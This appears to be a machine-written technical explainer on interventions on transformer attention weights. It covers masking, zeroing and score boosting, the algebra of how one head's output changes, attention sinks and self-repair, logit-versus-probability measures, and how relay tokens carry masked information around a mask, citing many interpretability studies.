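# Do interventions on attention weights reliably control what a transformer outputs?

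## What does it mean to intervene on attention weights?

Almost all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. Given a text, a transformer computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Attention is the part of the network that brings together the information this requires from different places in the text. At each place, it gives every earlier place a number between 0 and 1, called the attention weight, and copies information from those places in proportion to their weights. Researchers can intervene on these weights by overwriting them while a model runs. Some do this to find out which words an answer depended on, others to make a model follow an instruction more closely or ignore a passage.

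### From a prompt to probabilities

Most of these models are decoder-only transformers, which write from left to right, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one, taken from a fixed vocabulary. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, lay out the computation for two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, whose vocabularies hold about 50,000 tokens. The model first looks up a vector for each token, its embedding. Then the layers, 48 in this version of GPT-2 and 28 in GPT-J, add to that vector one after another. If $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some normalisation steps,

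$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + u_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $u_i^{\ell}$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and $m_i^{\ell}$ the output of its MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position by itself. The running sum at a position is its residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel: every layer reads from it and adds its own output, and what a layer has added stays there unless a later layer actively deletes it.

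After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into one raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A softmax (exponentiate each number, then divide by the total) turns the logits into probabilities. For example, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) report in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that after "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned 22.4% to "she" and 3.1% to "he". To write a longer text, the model picks a token, appends it and runs again.

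Each layer has several attention heads working side by side. From the residual stream at every position, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The attention score for a reading position $i$ and a position $j$ is the dot product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key, scaled by the square root of their dimension $d$. A softmax over the scores gives the attention weights, and the head adds up the value vectors in those proportions:

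$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{n\le i}e^{s_{in}}},\qquad r_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j$$

The head multiplies the result $r_i$ by one more matrix and adds it to the residual stream at position $i$. A built-in causal mask prevents each position from attending to later ones by setting their scores to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. In each head, the weights from one position sum to 1, so raising the weight on one token lowers the total weight on the others. During generation, the model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache and reuses them for each new token.

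Attention is the only component that moves information between positions, as Geva and colleagues point out. Any information the final position holds about the third word of the prompt came through attention weights, so attention looks like the obvious place to intervene.

The easiest way to see what queries and keys do is to replace them with those from another run. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text, a strip of panels that each held a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside the star. When they copied in the queries of eight heads from a run that had asked about the heart, the model named the letter in the heart in 81.0% of cases. Copying in keys instead, from an image with the panels arranged differently, directed the model to the star's position in that other image in 83.1% of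 cases.

Attention weights determine where a head reads, and value vectors determine what it copies from there. The two can vary independently, so a large weight on a token with an uninformative value vector does very little. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested this distinction on looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, using puzzles in which each node of a graph points to another. In a donor run, the model stood at node C, which pointed to D. In the receiving run, it stood at A, which pointed to B, while C in that graph pointed to E. They copied one head's attention weights from the donor run into the receiving run and left the receiving run's values unchanged. If weights only determine where the head reads, it should now read the entry for C and produce E, an answer that neither run gave by itself. It did so in 77.8% of cases.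 Copying the head's whole output, weights and values together, produced D in 80.9%. With sixteen heads of Ouro, a language model with 2.6 billion parameters, the corresponding figures were 71.1% and 93.8%.

### Ways to change a weight

Let $X$ be the positions of a span of text, such as an instruction, and let $\mu=\sum_{j\in X}a_{ij}$ be the attention mass that reading position $i$ gives to that span. The table shows how common interventions change the weights of one head.

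| Intervention | Weights on $X$ | Other weights | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking: set the scores on $X$ to $-\infty$ | $0$ | $a_{ij}/(1-\mu)$ | $1$ |
| Zeroing the weights after the softmax | $0$ | $a_{ij}$ | $1-\mu$ |
| Multiplying the weights by $\lambda$ after the softmax | $\lambda a_{ij}$ | $a_{ij}$ | $1+(\lambda-1)\mu$ |
| Adding $c$ to the scores | $e^{c}a_{ij}/(1-\mu+e^{c}\mu)$ | $a_{ij}/(1-\mu+e^{c}\mu)$ | $1$ |
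| Uniform pattern | $1/i$ | $1/i$ | $1$ |
| Pattern $a^{*}$ from another prompt | $a^{*}_{ij}$ | $a^{*}_{ij}$ | $1$ |

Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an experimenter wants to suppress the third. Masking it changes the weights to 0.625, 0.375 and 0, because the other two tokens take over its share. Zeroing it leaves 0.5, 0.3 and 0, so the weights sum to only 0.8. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) ran erasure tests on text classifiers with an attention layer near the output. They zeroed weights and rescaled the rest to sum to 1, which is equivalent to masking. They reasoned that without rescaling, the attention layer's output would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training, and measurements might then reflect little of the classifier's normal behaviour.

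Adding a constant to an attention score is a milder intervention than masking. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, note that adding $c$ to a score multiplies its softmax numerator by $e^c$. With $c=\ln 4$, about 1.39, a token's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Multiplying the weight by 4 after the softmax gives 0.8 instead, and the weights then sum to 1.6 unless they are rescaled. *The Safety Operator* (2026) describes PASTA, an early steering method, as multiplying the weights on highlighted text by a factor above 1, while Guardieiro and colleagues describe it as multiplying all the other weights by a factor below 1. These descriptions are compatible because, once the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, only the ratio between the two groups' factors affects the result.

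Replacing a head's whole attention pattern instead tests whether the output depends on where the head attends for that particular input. Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and gave a head the weights it would have had if the last word were "he". *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) replaces the patterns with constant ones, averaged over many inputs. Across several pretrained models and six tasks, performance fell by an average of only 8% relative to the baseline. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) restricts heads to the first token and the current one, a form of masking meant to keep the model operating in a reasonably normal range.

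All the formulas in the table assume that the head's input is unchanged. If the intervention covers several layers, the earlier cuts alter the residual streams from which later heads compute their queries and keys, so even the weights that weren't targeted will change.

### Scope: which connections the intervention cuts

To describe an experiment, a row of the table would also need to specify the heads, layers, reading positions, and generation steps to which the change applies.

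In an experiment they called attention knockout, Geva and colleagues gave GPT-2 prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" and blocked only the final position from reading the subject, in all heads, within a window of nine of the model's 48 layers. In the middle-to-upper layers, this lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) blocked every later token from reading a chosen sentence, in every head and layer of a 48-layer reasoning model. If the masked text is ten tokens long and a hundred tokens follow it, the first procedure cuts 90 connections, counting one head per layer, and the second cuts 48,000. With the first procedure, the final position can still read the subject in layers outside the window, and the tokens in between can act as relay tokens, reading the subject and passing the information on.

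Blocking a few attention heads can be enough to change most of a model's answers. At a single reading position, Gandikota and colleagues blocked 16 of their model's 1,152 heads from attending to the prompt text, choosing heads that earlier tests had shown to carry the location of the answer. The model kept its original answer in only 7.8% of cases, against 99.8% when they blocked 16 random heads from the same layers. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) uses a simpler rule, selecting the 5% or 1% of heads that attend most to a given block of text. Limiting the intervention to so few heads is sensible there because about 90% of heads gave the block less than 1% of their attention.

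The effects of intervening on separate heads may not add up to their joint effect. Vig and colleagues found that the joint effect of all heads differed from the sum of the single effects by at most 11.3%. *The Thinking Leakage*, which replaced the outputs of single heads with those from a further-trained copy of the model, reports effects that were not additive, some of them negative. The two studies used different models and interventions, so their results do not contradict each other, but additivity should be checked rather than assumed.

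The effect of masking attention can change sign depending on which layers are masked. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) blocks attention from the final position to one region of the prompt at a time, in windows of five layers. In one decoder-only model, masking the worked examples lowered the probability of the correct answer in some windows and raised it in others, so it would be accurate to say that the examples "helped" for only part of the network.

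It is easy to forget to specify which generation steps a mask applies to. If the mask is applied only after the model has processed the prompt, the KV cache already holds keys and values computed for other tokens while they could still attend to the masked text. If the mask is lifted after the first new token, the second new token attends to that text as usual. Experiments often avoid part of this problem by feeding the model a fixed text and measuring its predictions along the way, so that the model's own wording cannot drift.

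*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) is a good example of how to report these interventions. For each knockout, a table lists which tokens can no longer attend to which others, and the question the knockout should answer. The knockouts apply to every head, either in windows of four layers or in all layers. As a control, the study also blocks other kinds of connections in the same layers, because any knockout changes the computation and might do damage for reasons unrelated to the text.

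### What is uncertain

An experimenter can set an attention weight to exactly zero or 0.5 and read the number back to check, but how much this controls the output probabilities is uncertain. The change in the head's output depends on the value vectors. The MLPs and later heads then compute on an altered residual stream, and other positions may still carry the same information. The logits reflect all of these effects together.

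### Direct and total effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, supply the vocabulary for the part of that question that concerns the rest of the network. Let $Z$ be a component, such as the output of one attention layer, let $Y$ be the logit of interest, and let $M$ stand for all the other components. The total effect of changing $Z$ from $z$ to $z'$ is the difference in $Y$ when everything downstream recomputes. The direct effect is the difference when all other components keep the values $m$ they had in the unaltered run:

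$$\mathrm{TE}=Y(\mathrm{do}(Z=z'))-Y(\mathrm{do}(Z=z))$$

$$\mathrm{DE}=Y(\mathrm{do}(Z=z',\,M=m))-Y(\mathrm{do}(Z=z))$$

The "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposes. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of "Apple", and after its removal later layers add 1.5 more than before, an offsetting change that researchers call self-repair. The direct effect of the removal is −2 and the total effect is −0.5. An ordinary ablation removes something and lets the model run on, so it measures the total effect. To isolate the direct effect, researchers use path patching, which changes a component's output only along chosen routes to the logits, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains.

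McGrath and colleagues point out that only components at the final position can affect the next token directly, because anything computed at an earlier position needs at least one more attention head to carry it to the final position. An experimenter who changes attention weights at earlier positions in the prompt therefore relies entirely on indirect effects.

Papers in this literature define "total effect" and "direct effect" differently. Vig and colleagues measure the effect of changing the prompt. When "nurse" becomes "man", the ratio of "he" to "she" rises from 0.14 to 13.1, a total effect of about 92.6 on their proportional scale. They call the part of an effect that passes through a chosen head indirect, and the part that bypasses it direct. Bogdan and colleagues say that masking a sentence isolates its direct effect on a later sentence, because the text in between stays fixed. But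 the network still recomputes its internal states, so by McGrath and colleagues' definition this is a total effect of the mask.

### Three kinds of control

Suppose a model is given the prompt "Ana moved to Oslo. She likes the city. Ana lives in" and assigns "Oslo" a probability of 0.90 as the next token (the numbers here are invented). To make that answer less likely, an experimenter masks the final position's attention to the word "Oslo" in every layer and head, and the probability falls to 0.60. This is an example of directional control, because the intervention moved the target probability in the intended direction.

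Quantitative control also requires predicting how much the output will change from the size of the intervention. Suppose the final position had given "Oslo" 12% of its attention, averaged over heads. No rule lets us predict a drop of 0.30 from that 12%. The drop also need not be proportional to the intervention. Halving the weights instead of removing them might produce a drop of only 0.02, rather than the 0.15 that proportional scaling would predict.

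Exclusion means that the text has no influence on the output at all. If $x$ and $x'$ are any two texts of equal length that could stand in the masked place, then with the mask on

$$p(y\mid x,\text{rest})=p(y\mid x',\text{rest})$$

for every possible next token $y$. This suggests a test. The experimenter keeps the mask and changes "Oslo" to "Rome" in the prompt. If the probability of "Oslo" now falls from 0.60 to 0.03, the masked word had been getting through all along, most likely by way of "city", which could still read it.

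Excluding a token's influence also doesn't give the experimenter control over which way the output changes. Suppose the middle sentence were "Norway's capital suits her", and the experimenter blocked every later token from attending to "Oslo", in all layers and from the start. The word could no longer affect the answer, but the model might well still output "Oslo" with a probability of 0.90, because it could infer the city from "Norway's capital".

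## How much can one changed attention weight move the output?

A few lines of algebra give the exact effect of changing one attention weight within a single head. This effect depends on the value vectors as much as on the weight. The change then passes through a normalisation step and a softmax, either of which can shrink or enlarge it, before it becomes a change in probability.

### The algebra of one head

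Take one head at one reading position and hold its inputs fixed. Let $a_j$ be its attention weight on token $j$, $v_j$ that token's value vector, and $o=\sum_i a_iv_i$ the head's output. Masking token $j$ removes $a_jv_j$ from this sum and multiplies every other weight by $1/(1-a_j)$. The new output is

$$o'=\frac{o-a_jv_j}{1-a_j}$$

and subtracting the old output gives

$$o'-o=\frac{o-a_jv_j-(1-a_j)\,o}{1-a_j}=\frac{a_j}{1-a_j}\,(o-v_j)$$

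So masking the token moves the output directly away from $v_j$. The distance depends on the token's weight and on how different $v_j$ was from the original output $o$. If $v_j$ equals $o$, masking the token doesn't change the output, however large its weight.

Research on reducing memory use also relies on this formula. Deleting a token's key and value from the KV cache has the same effect on a head as masking the token, so *PeekKV* (Go and Park, 2026) uses the formula to decide which tokens to delete, as *CAOTE* (2025) did earlier. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a token matters only if it receives a non-negligible weight and its value differs meaningfully from the head's current output.

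Zeroing the weight after the softmax, without rescaling the others, instead changes the output by $-a_jv_j$, which doesn't depend on the other tokens' value vectors. Ranking the same tokens by how much they affect the output can therefore give opposite orders under the two interventions. Suppose, for example, that value vectors are single numbers and a head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With the values below, the head's output is 4.

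| Token | Weight | Value | Change from masking | Change from zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Second | 0.3 | 8 | −1.7 | −2.4 |
| Third | 0.2 | −2 | +1.5 | +0.4 |

The first token gets half of the attention, but masking it changes nothing because its value happens to equal the weighted average of the other two values. The third token has the smallest weight, yet masking it raises the output from 4 to 5.5. An experimenter who zeroed the weights instead would conclude that the first token matters five times as much as the third.

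The algebra works for raising a weight too. Let $u$ be the attention-weighted average of all the other tokens' value vectors, so that $o=a_jv_j+(1-a_j)u$. If the weight on token $j$ moves from $a_j$ to $a_j'$ and the other tokens share the remainder in their old proportions, the output changes by

$$(a_j'-a_j)(v_j-u)$$

Changing this one weight can only move the head's output along a straight line, from $u$ at a weight of 0 to $v_j$ at a weight of 1. The size of the change in output is exactly proportional to the change in the weight, but not to the change in the attention score. Adding $\ln 4$ to a score raises a weight of 0.2 to 0.5, as in the previous section, but adding it twice more raises the weight to 0.8 and then to only 0.94.

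### Large weights on short value vectors

Attention sinks are tokens, usually the first in the text, that receive a great deal of attention and have short value vectors. Zeroing a sink's weight barely changes the head's output, since $a_jv_j$ is close to zero. Masking the sink can change the output much more, because the remaining weights are scaled up to sum to one. With $v_j\approx 0$, the new output is about $o/(1-a_j)$, so masking a sink that held 80% of the attention makes the head's output about five times as long. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* describes the sink's weight as an implicit gate, because the head's output is $1-a_{\text{sink}}$ times what the other tokens alone would produce.

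The derivation in that 2026 paper approximates the sink's value vector as zero, but the actual vector can still matter. In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that controls a robot from camera images and instructions, on simulated kitchen tasks. Its sink is a marker at the start of the prompt. Zeroing that marker's value vector raised the robot's success rate by 13.2 percentage points in one run and by 6.0 in another. The second result is weak evidence because its confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 11.8, but both runs suggest that the sink's value vector affects the output.

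Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, propose a measure that takes the value vectors into account. A token's contribution weight is

$$c_j=a_j\,\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o\rVert}\,\cos(o,v_j)$$

with the value vectors and output taken after the head's last matrix. It is the share of the output, along the output's own direction, that comes from token $j$. The shares sum to 1, and a token that pulls against the rest has a negative one. In four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they removed the tokens that various measures ranked highest or lowest, and recorded how much worse the models predicted text. Contribution weights identified the important tokens best and raw attention weights worst.

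However, they removed tokens by zeroing value vectors, which is the operation that $c_j$ describes. Masking a token instead makes the output grow along its old direction by a fraction $(a_j-c_j)/(1-a_j)$, by the algebra above. Masking a token whose contribution equals its weight therefore doesn't change the output's length in that direction. This is true of the first token in the invented example, which has a weight of 0.5 and a contribution of 0.5.

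### Two tokens with the same content

When two tokens hold the same information, masking either one may have no effect. Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, illustrate this with a head that gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, where the values are 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. If an experimenter masks the first token, the softmax moves its share to the second, which has the same value, and the output is still 1. Masking the second token alone does equally little. Masking both sends all the attention to the third token, and the output drops to 0. (The third weight has to be very slightly above zero for this to work, as it would be in a real softmax.)

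Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. It happens within a single softmax, so it doesn't require compensation by later heads. It also depends on rescaling, so zeroing one of the two weights after the softmax would have lowered the output to 0.5.

The general rule for masking several tokens at once appears in Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*. For a set of tokens $X$ with total attention mass $\mu$,

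$$o'-o=\frac{\sum_{j\in X}a_j(o-v_j)}{1-\mu}$$

The numerator adds up the tokens' contributions, but the denominator shrinks as more tokens are masked, so the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. For two tokens with weights of 0.05 each, the joint change is about 6% larger than the sum. With weights of 0.4 each, it is three times as large. The effects of masking tokens one at a time approximate the joint effect reasonably well when the weights are small, but poorly when a few tokens hold most of the attention.

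Gradients have the same blind spot. Many interpretability methods use them because one backward pass through the network estimates the importance of every attention score at once, whereas masking requires a new run for each. Let $z$ be the logit of interest, $s_j$ the attention score of token $j$, and $g_j=\frac{\partial z}{\partial o}\cdot v_j$ the effect on the logit of reading a little more of $v_j$. Then

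$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j}=a_j\Big(g_j-\sum_k a_kg_k\Big)$$

Suppose that every token with a substantial weight has roughly the same $g_j$, say $c$. Since those weights sum to almost 1, the sum in the bracket is also roughly $c$, and the gradient is close to zero. The value vectors can differ, as long as they raise or lower this logit by about the same amount. The bracket is again the difference between $v_j$ and $o$, measured along the direction that affects the logit.

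Edin and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice in seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using six datasets. They selected sets of attention weights in which several tokens contributed substantially to the output. They then ablated the two largest scores separately and together, and compared the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. They estimated each effect from the gradient at the head, without rerunning the rest of the model, so that other components couldn't compensate. The joint effect was consistently larger than the sum, and they conclude that attention self-repair is common in large language models.

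In this test, the shrinking denominator makes the joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects whenever both ablations shift the logit the same way, so the size of the gap is more informative than the fact that there is one.

Value vectors are typically not very similar, though. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports a median cosine similarity of about 0.1 between the value vectors of ordinary tokens in Llama and Mistral models, and about 0.4 in Gemma. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Two tokens that match the same query may well have more similar value vectors than a random pair, for instance when a name occurs twice.

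The null result from masking one of two such tokens can mislead someone who wants to explain the output, but not someone who wants to control it. Edin and colleagues, who want to explain outputs, argue that both tokens deserve credit, just as two soldiers who fire fatal shots at the same moment are both responsible for the death. For controlling the output, the null result is correct, because masking that token alone will not change the answer.

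### Small weights with large effects

Removing tokens that receive little attention can also change the attention output substantially. In *MOMENTKV*, Li, Li and Lan (2026) ran Llama-3-8B on texts of 4,096 tokens and cached only the 128 tokens that had accumulated the most attention. The discarded tokens had held less than 8% of the attention mass on average, but removing them changed the attention output by more than 20% on average, and by more than 60% in some of the shallowest layers.

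The straight-line formula gives the error from discarding tokens as $\mu(v_X-u)$, where $\mu$ is the attention mass on the discarded tokens, $v_X$ is their average value vector, and $u$ is the average for the retained tokens. The size of the error is the mass times the distance between the two averages. Li and colleagues found that these averages were nearly at right angles in every layer. Rescaling the remaining weights can make up for lost length, but it can't add a direction missing from the retained tokens' value vectors.

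Direction probably explains only part of the error. If the two averages were at a right angle and had the same length, discarding 8% of the attention mass would produce an error of about 12%. For the error to reach 20%, the discarded average would have to be about twice as long as the retained one. This calculation is rough because the published figures are averages over layers, but attention sinks would account for such a difference in length. A method that keeps the most-attended tokens keeps the sinks, and their short value vectors shorten the retained average.

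The result shows that the effects of many tiny weights need not cancel out. It concerns almost 4,000 tokens together, with an average weight of about 0.002% each, so it doesn't show that one tiny weight can do the same damage. Zhang and colleagues checked for cancellation among low-attention tokens in three models that handle long texts. In 76.5% to 91.2% of the combinations of layer, head and reading position, depending on the model, there was some direction in which every removal pushed the output at least slightly. This agreement was typically weak, but it adds up across thousands of tokens.

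A large relative error in a head's output may still have little effect on the model. If a head spends most of its attention on a sink, its output vector is short, and 20% of a short vector adds little to the residual stream. Go and Park therefore measure the change after the head's last matrix, as it enters the residual stream. Li and colleagues give more direct evidence that the lost text mattered. On LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.3 with the full cache and 43.2 with 128 tokens chosen by another selection method. Adding back an estimate of the missing attention output, with the same selection method, raised the score to 45.6.

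Zheng and colleagues tested whether the direction of value vectors matters when attention weights are held fixed. Their robot model plans 50 movements at a time, with one token for each. They replaced the value vectors of two of these tokens with vectors from a different scene, rescaled to the original length so that only the direction changed. When the two tokens were near the start of the plan, the robot's success rate fell by 28.4 percentage points. When they were the first and last tokens, which receive slightly more than an even share of attention, it fell by only 3.2 to 7.2 points. The comparison is a little unfair because the robot carries out only the first five movements of each plan and never reaches the last one. Still, a 28-point drop with the edited tokens' weights unchanged is hard to reconcile with the view that weights alone determine a token's influence.

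### From the head's output to the logits

Consider only the direct effect of a head at the final position. Let $W_O$ be the head's last matrix, and let $e_y$ be the output vector of token $y$, whose dot product with the normalised residual stream is that token's logit. The change in the logit difference between two candidates $y$ and $y'$ is then approximately

$$\frac{(e_y-e_{y'})\cdot W_O(o'-o)}{\sigma}$$

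where $\sigma$ is the factor by which the normalisation step divides. Direction matters here a second time. Masking a token may change the head's output a great deal and still leave the choice between "Oslo" and "Rome" untouched, if the change is at right angles to the difference between their output vectors.

The formula is approximate because $\sigma$ depends on the whole residual stream, including the part that the intervention changes. For example, a residual stream might have only two components, 6 in the direction that favours "Oslo" and 8 at right angles to it. Its length is 10, so the "Oslo" component is 0.60 after division by the length. If an intervention removes 2 units from that component, a fixed scale would give 0.40. But the intervention also shortens the vector to about 8.9, so the normalised component is 0.45, and normalisation has undone about a quarter of the fall. An intervention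 that instead removes 4 units from the other component raises the normalised "Oslo" component to 0.83, although the component before normalisation is still 6.

Researchers often treat the normalisation scale as fixed, a shortcut called direct logit attribution. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared this shortcut with the true direct effects of attention heads in a GPT-2 model. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the true effect. The two agreed exactly in a version of the model without normalisation. So a prediction of the logit change from a head's output can be wrong by about half, even with compensation by later layers excluded.

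### From logits to probabilities

With two candidate answers and a logit difference of $d$ between them, the final softmax gives the first a probability of

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Suppose an intervention lowers $d$ by 2. If the probability starts at 0.9999, it falls to 0.9993, a change too small to notice in the model's answers. If it starts at 0.73, it falls to 0.27 and the preferred answer flips. In both cases the intervention divides the odds by the same factor, $e^2$ or about 7.4. The second case shows the largest change that lowering $d$ by 2 can make to a two-way probability, about 46 percentage points.

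In the previous section's invented example, masking "Oslo" lowered its probability from 0.90 to 0.60, a fall of about 1.8 in the log of the odds. If the probability had started at 0.9999, the same fall would have lowered it only to 0.9994. An experimenter therefore needs to know the starting probability to predict the change in probability, even if every earlier step is predictable.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a guide to experiments that copy internal states from one run into another, recommends measuring effects as logit differences because components add their outputs to the residual stream. A component can easily add 1 to a logit difference, but it has no simple way to add 20 percentage points to a probability. Adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 point or by 40, depending on the baseline.

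The choice of measure can change what an experiment appears to find. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) restored the outputs of MLPs in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time, to locate where the model recalls facts. The effects appeared much more concentrated on the last token of the subject when measured in probabilities (a ratio of 4.33) than in logit differences (1.22). With a different way of corrupting the prompt, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77.

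A single logit is hard to interpret without the others, since adding the same number to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. If masking lowers the logit of "Oslo" from 5 to 4 and that of "Rome" from 5 to 2, the probability of "Oslo" rises from 0.50 to 0.88, assuming these are the only two candidates. The difference between two logits avoids this problem but doesn't show which of them changed. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that when a model favours the wrong answer, damaging it may flatten its predictions, which improves the logit difference without making the model any better at finding the right answer.

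Changes to unlikely answers can also be easier to see in logits than in probabilities. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of multiple-choice questions, notes that when a component pushes down an unlikely answer, the effect may be visible in the logits but vanish after the softmax, because the answer's probability is close to zero both before and after the change. The study reports both measures.

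When averaged over prompts, the logit difference and the probability can even change in opposite directions. For example, an intervention might lower the logit difference from 9 to 5 on one prompt and raise it from 0 to 1 on another, so the average logit difference falls by 1.5. The probability drops by less than one percentage point on the first prompt but rises from 0.50 to 0.73 on the second, so the average probability rises by about 11 points.

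## How does masked information reach the output by other routes?

When an experimenter blocks attention from the answer position to a word, the word's content may still be available elsewhere. Later tokens' representations may contain a copy of it, another sentence may imply the same thing, or the model may have learned the fact in training. If the answer doesn't change, experimenters need control runs to tell which of these happened.

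### Relay tokens

The simplest detour needs two layers and three positions: a source token $s$, a later relay token $r$, and the answer position $t$, where the model predicts the next token. In the example about Ana, these could be "Oslo", "city" and the final "in".

1. In layer 1, a head at "city" attends to "Oslo" and adds what it copies to the residual stream at "city".
2. In layer 2, a head at "in" attends to "city". It copies a value vector that depends on the residual stream there, which now holds information about Oslo.

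Neither step involves attention from "in" to "Oslo". Let $W^{(\ell)}$ be the matrix that maps a position's residual stream to what the head in layer $\ell$ copies from it. With one head per layer, and leaving out the MLPs, normalisation and each position's attention to itself, the source's contribution to the answer position after layer 2 is

$$\Big(a^{(1)}_{ts}W^{(1)}+a^{(2)}_{ts}W^{(2)}+a^{(2)}_{tr}\,a^{(1)}_{rs}\,W^{(2)}W^{(1)}\Big)\,x_s$$

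Masking the answer position's attention to the source sets both $a_{ts}$ terms to zero but leaves the relay term. It can also strengthen the relay, because part of the source's attention weight shifts to the relay token.

A relay token can pass on the source word's position instead of the word itself. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) traces a chain in which a question token looks up a colour in the context and stores only the colour's position index. The answer token copies this index and uses it to find the right item elsewhere in the prompt. Someone who inspected the relay token for the colour word might find nothing and wrongly conclude that the mask had worked.

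### Counting the paths

In each layer, information either stays at its position or moves forward by one or more positions. A path from a source to an answer position $d$ tokens later is therefore a list of $L$ step lengths, one per layer, that add up to $d$. The number of such lists is

$$\binom{L+d-1}{d}$$

With two layers and a distance of 2, there are 3 paths, one for each term in the equation above. Two of them use only the direct edge, which covers the whole distance in one step. With 32 layers and a distance of 10, there are about 1.1 billion paths, and only 32 of them use only the direct edge. The table shows how many of those 1.1 billion paths various masks would leave open.

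| Who cannot read the source | In which layers | Paths left open |
|---|---|---|
| Answer position | One layer | All but 1 |
| Answer position | All 32 | All but 32 |
| Every later position | 9 to 32 | 1.03 billion (92%) |
| Every later position | 1 to 8 | 93 million (8%) |
| Every later position | All 32 | None |

These are counts of possible routes, and they don't measure how much information each route carries. Attention weights multiply along a path, so if every hop had a weight of 0.1, the average path in this example, with about eight hops, would carry a hundred-millionth of the source vector. Only 4,464 paths pass through exactly one relay token, and each of those would carry 1%. The product of the weights is itself only a rough estimate, because MLPs can amplify a faint signal and the matrices $W$ can shrink or rotate it.

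A few tokens can relay most of the information. Gandikota and colleagues asked their vision-language model for the letter inside a named shape, using a prompt that ended in a colon. At the word "star", the model computes which panel of the image holds the star, and 16 heads at the colon later retrieve that location. The researchers gave those heads value vectors from a run with a different answer, substituting them for one text token at a time. Substituting the shape word's vectors redirected the answer in 47.3% of cases, and substituting the question mark's did so in 9.9%. No other token's vectors redirected it in more than 0.2% of cases.

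### Cutting the direct edge and the relays

In the cleanest test of the relay route, researchers in the same study blocked different later tokens from attending to the shape word in 500 cases that the model had answered correctly.

| Tokens that could not read the shape word | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|
| The colon, where the model answers | 99.7% |
| The tokens between the shape word and the colon | 90.6% |
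| Both | 25.3% |

A control experiment blocked all later tokens from reading the token just before the shape word, and the model kept 99.9% of its answers. Cutting only the direct edge would have suggested that the colon hardly depended on the shape word. Made separately, the two cuts reduced the share of answers kept by less than 10 percentage points in total, but made together they reduced it by 75. Some of the remaining 25% may be correct by chance, since each image has only a few panels.

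This also explains why stopping just 16 heads at the colon from attending to any of the prompt text changed most answers, as the first section described. That mask cut those heads off from the relay tokens as well as the source.

Gandikota and colleagues found a second indirect route by which the model reads the letter from the image. When they blocked every head at the colon from reading the image, 98.5% of answers survived. When they instead blocked the tokens between the shape word and the colon, 96.4% survived. Blocking those tokens together with the 32 heads at the colon that normally read the letter left only 2.6%. They had first searched for substitute heads at the colon and found none. The tokens in between had already read the letter, whether or not the colon was masked, so this kind of backup doesn't require other components to compensate for the damage.

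Work on older models had already shown that blocking one token's attention to a word can have much less effect than blocking every token's attention to it. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) studied BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in missing words and reads in both directions. BERT had to choose the verb form that matched a singular or plural subject, such as "goes" or "go". Cutting the verb position's attention to the subject noun lowered accuracy by about 10%, while cutting every token's attention to the noun lowered it by up to 40%. They zeroed the weights after the softmax without rescaling the rest, so the exact figures may not carry over to masking, but the two results can be compared because both cuts used the same method.

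The results also suggest which layers each route uses. Cutting the direct edge in layers 6 to 10 alone produced nearly the full effect, while cutting all readers did the most damage in layers 2 to 8. The earlier range fits a relay, because the tokens in between have to pick up the noun's number before the verb position can read it from them.

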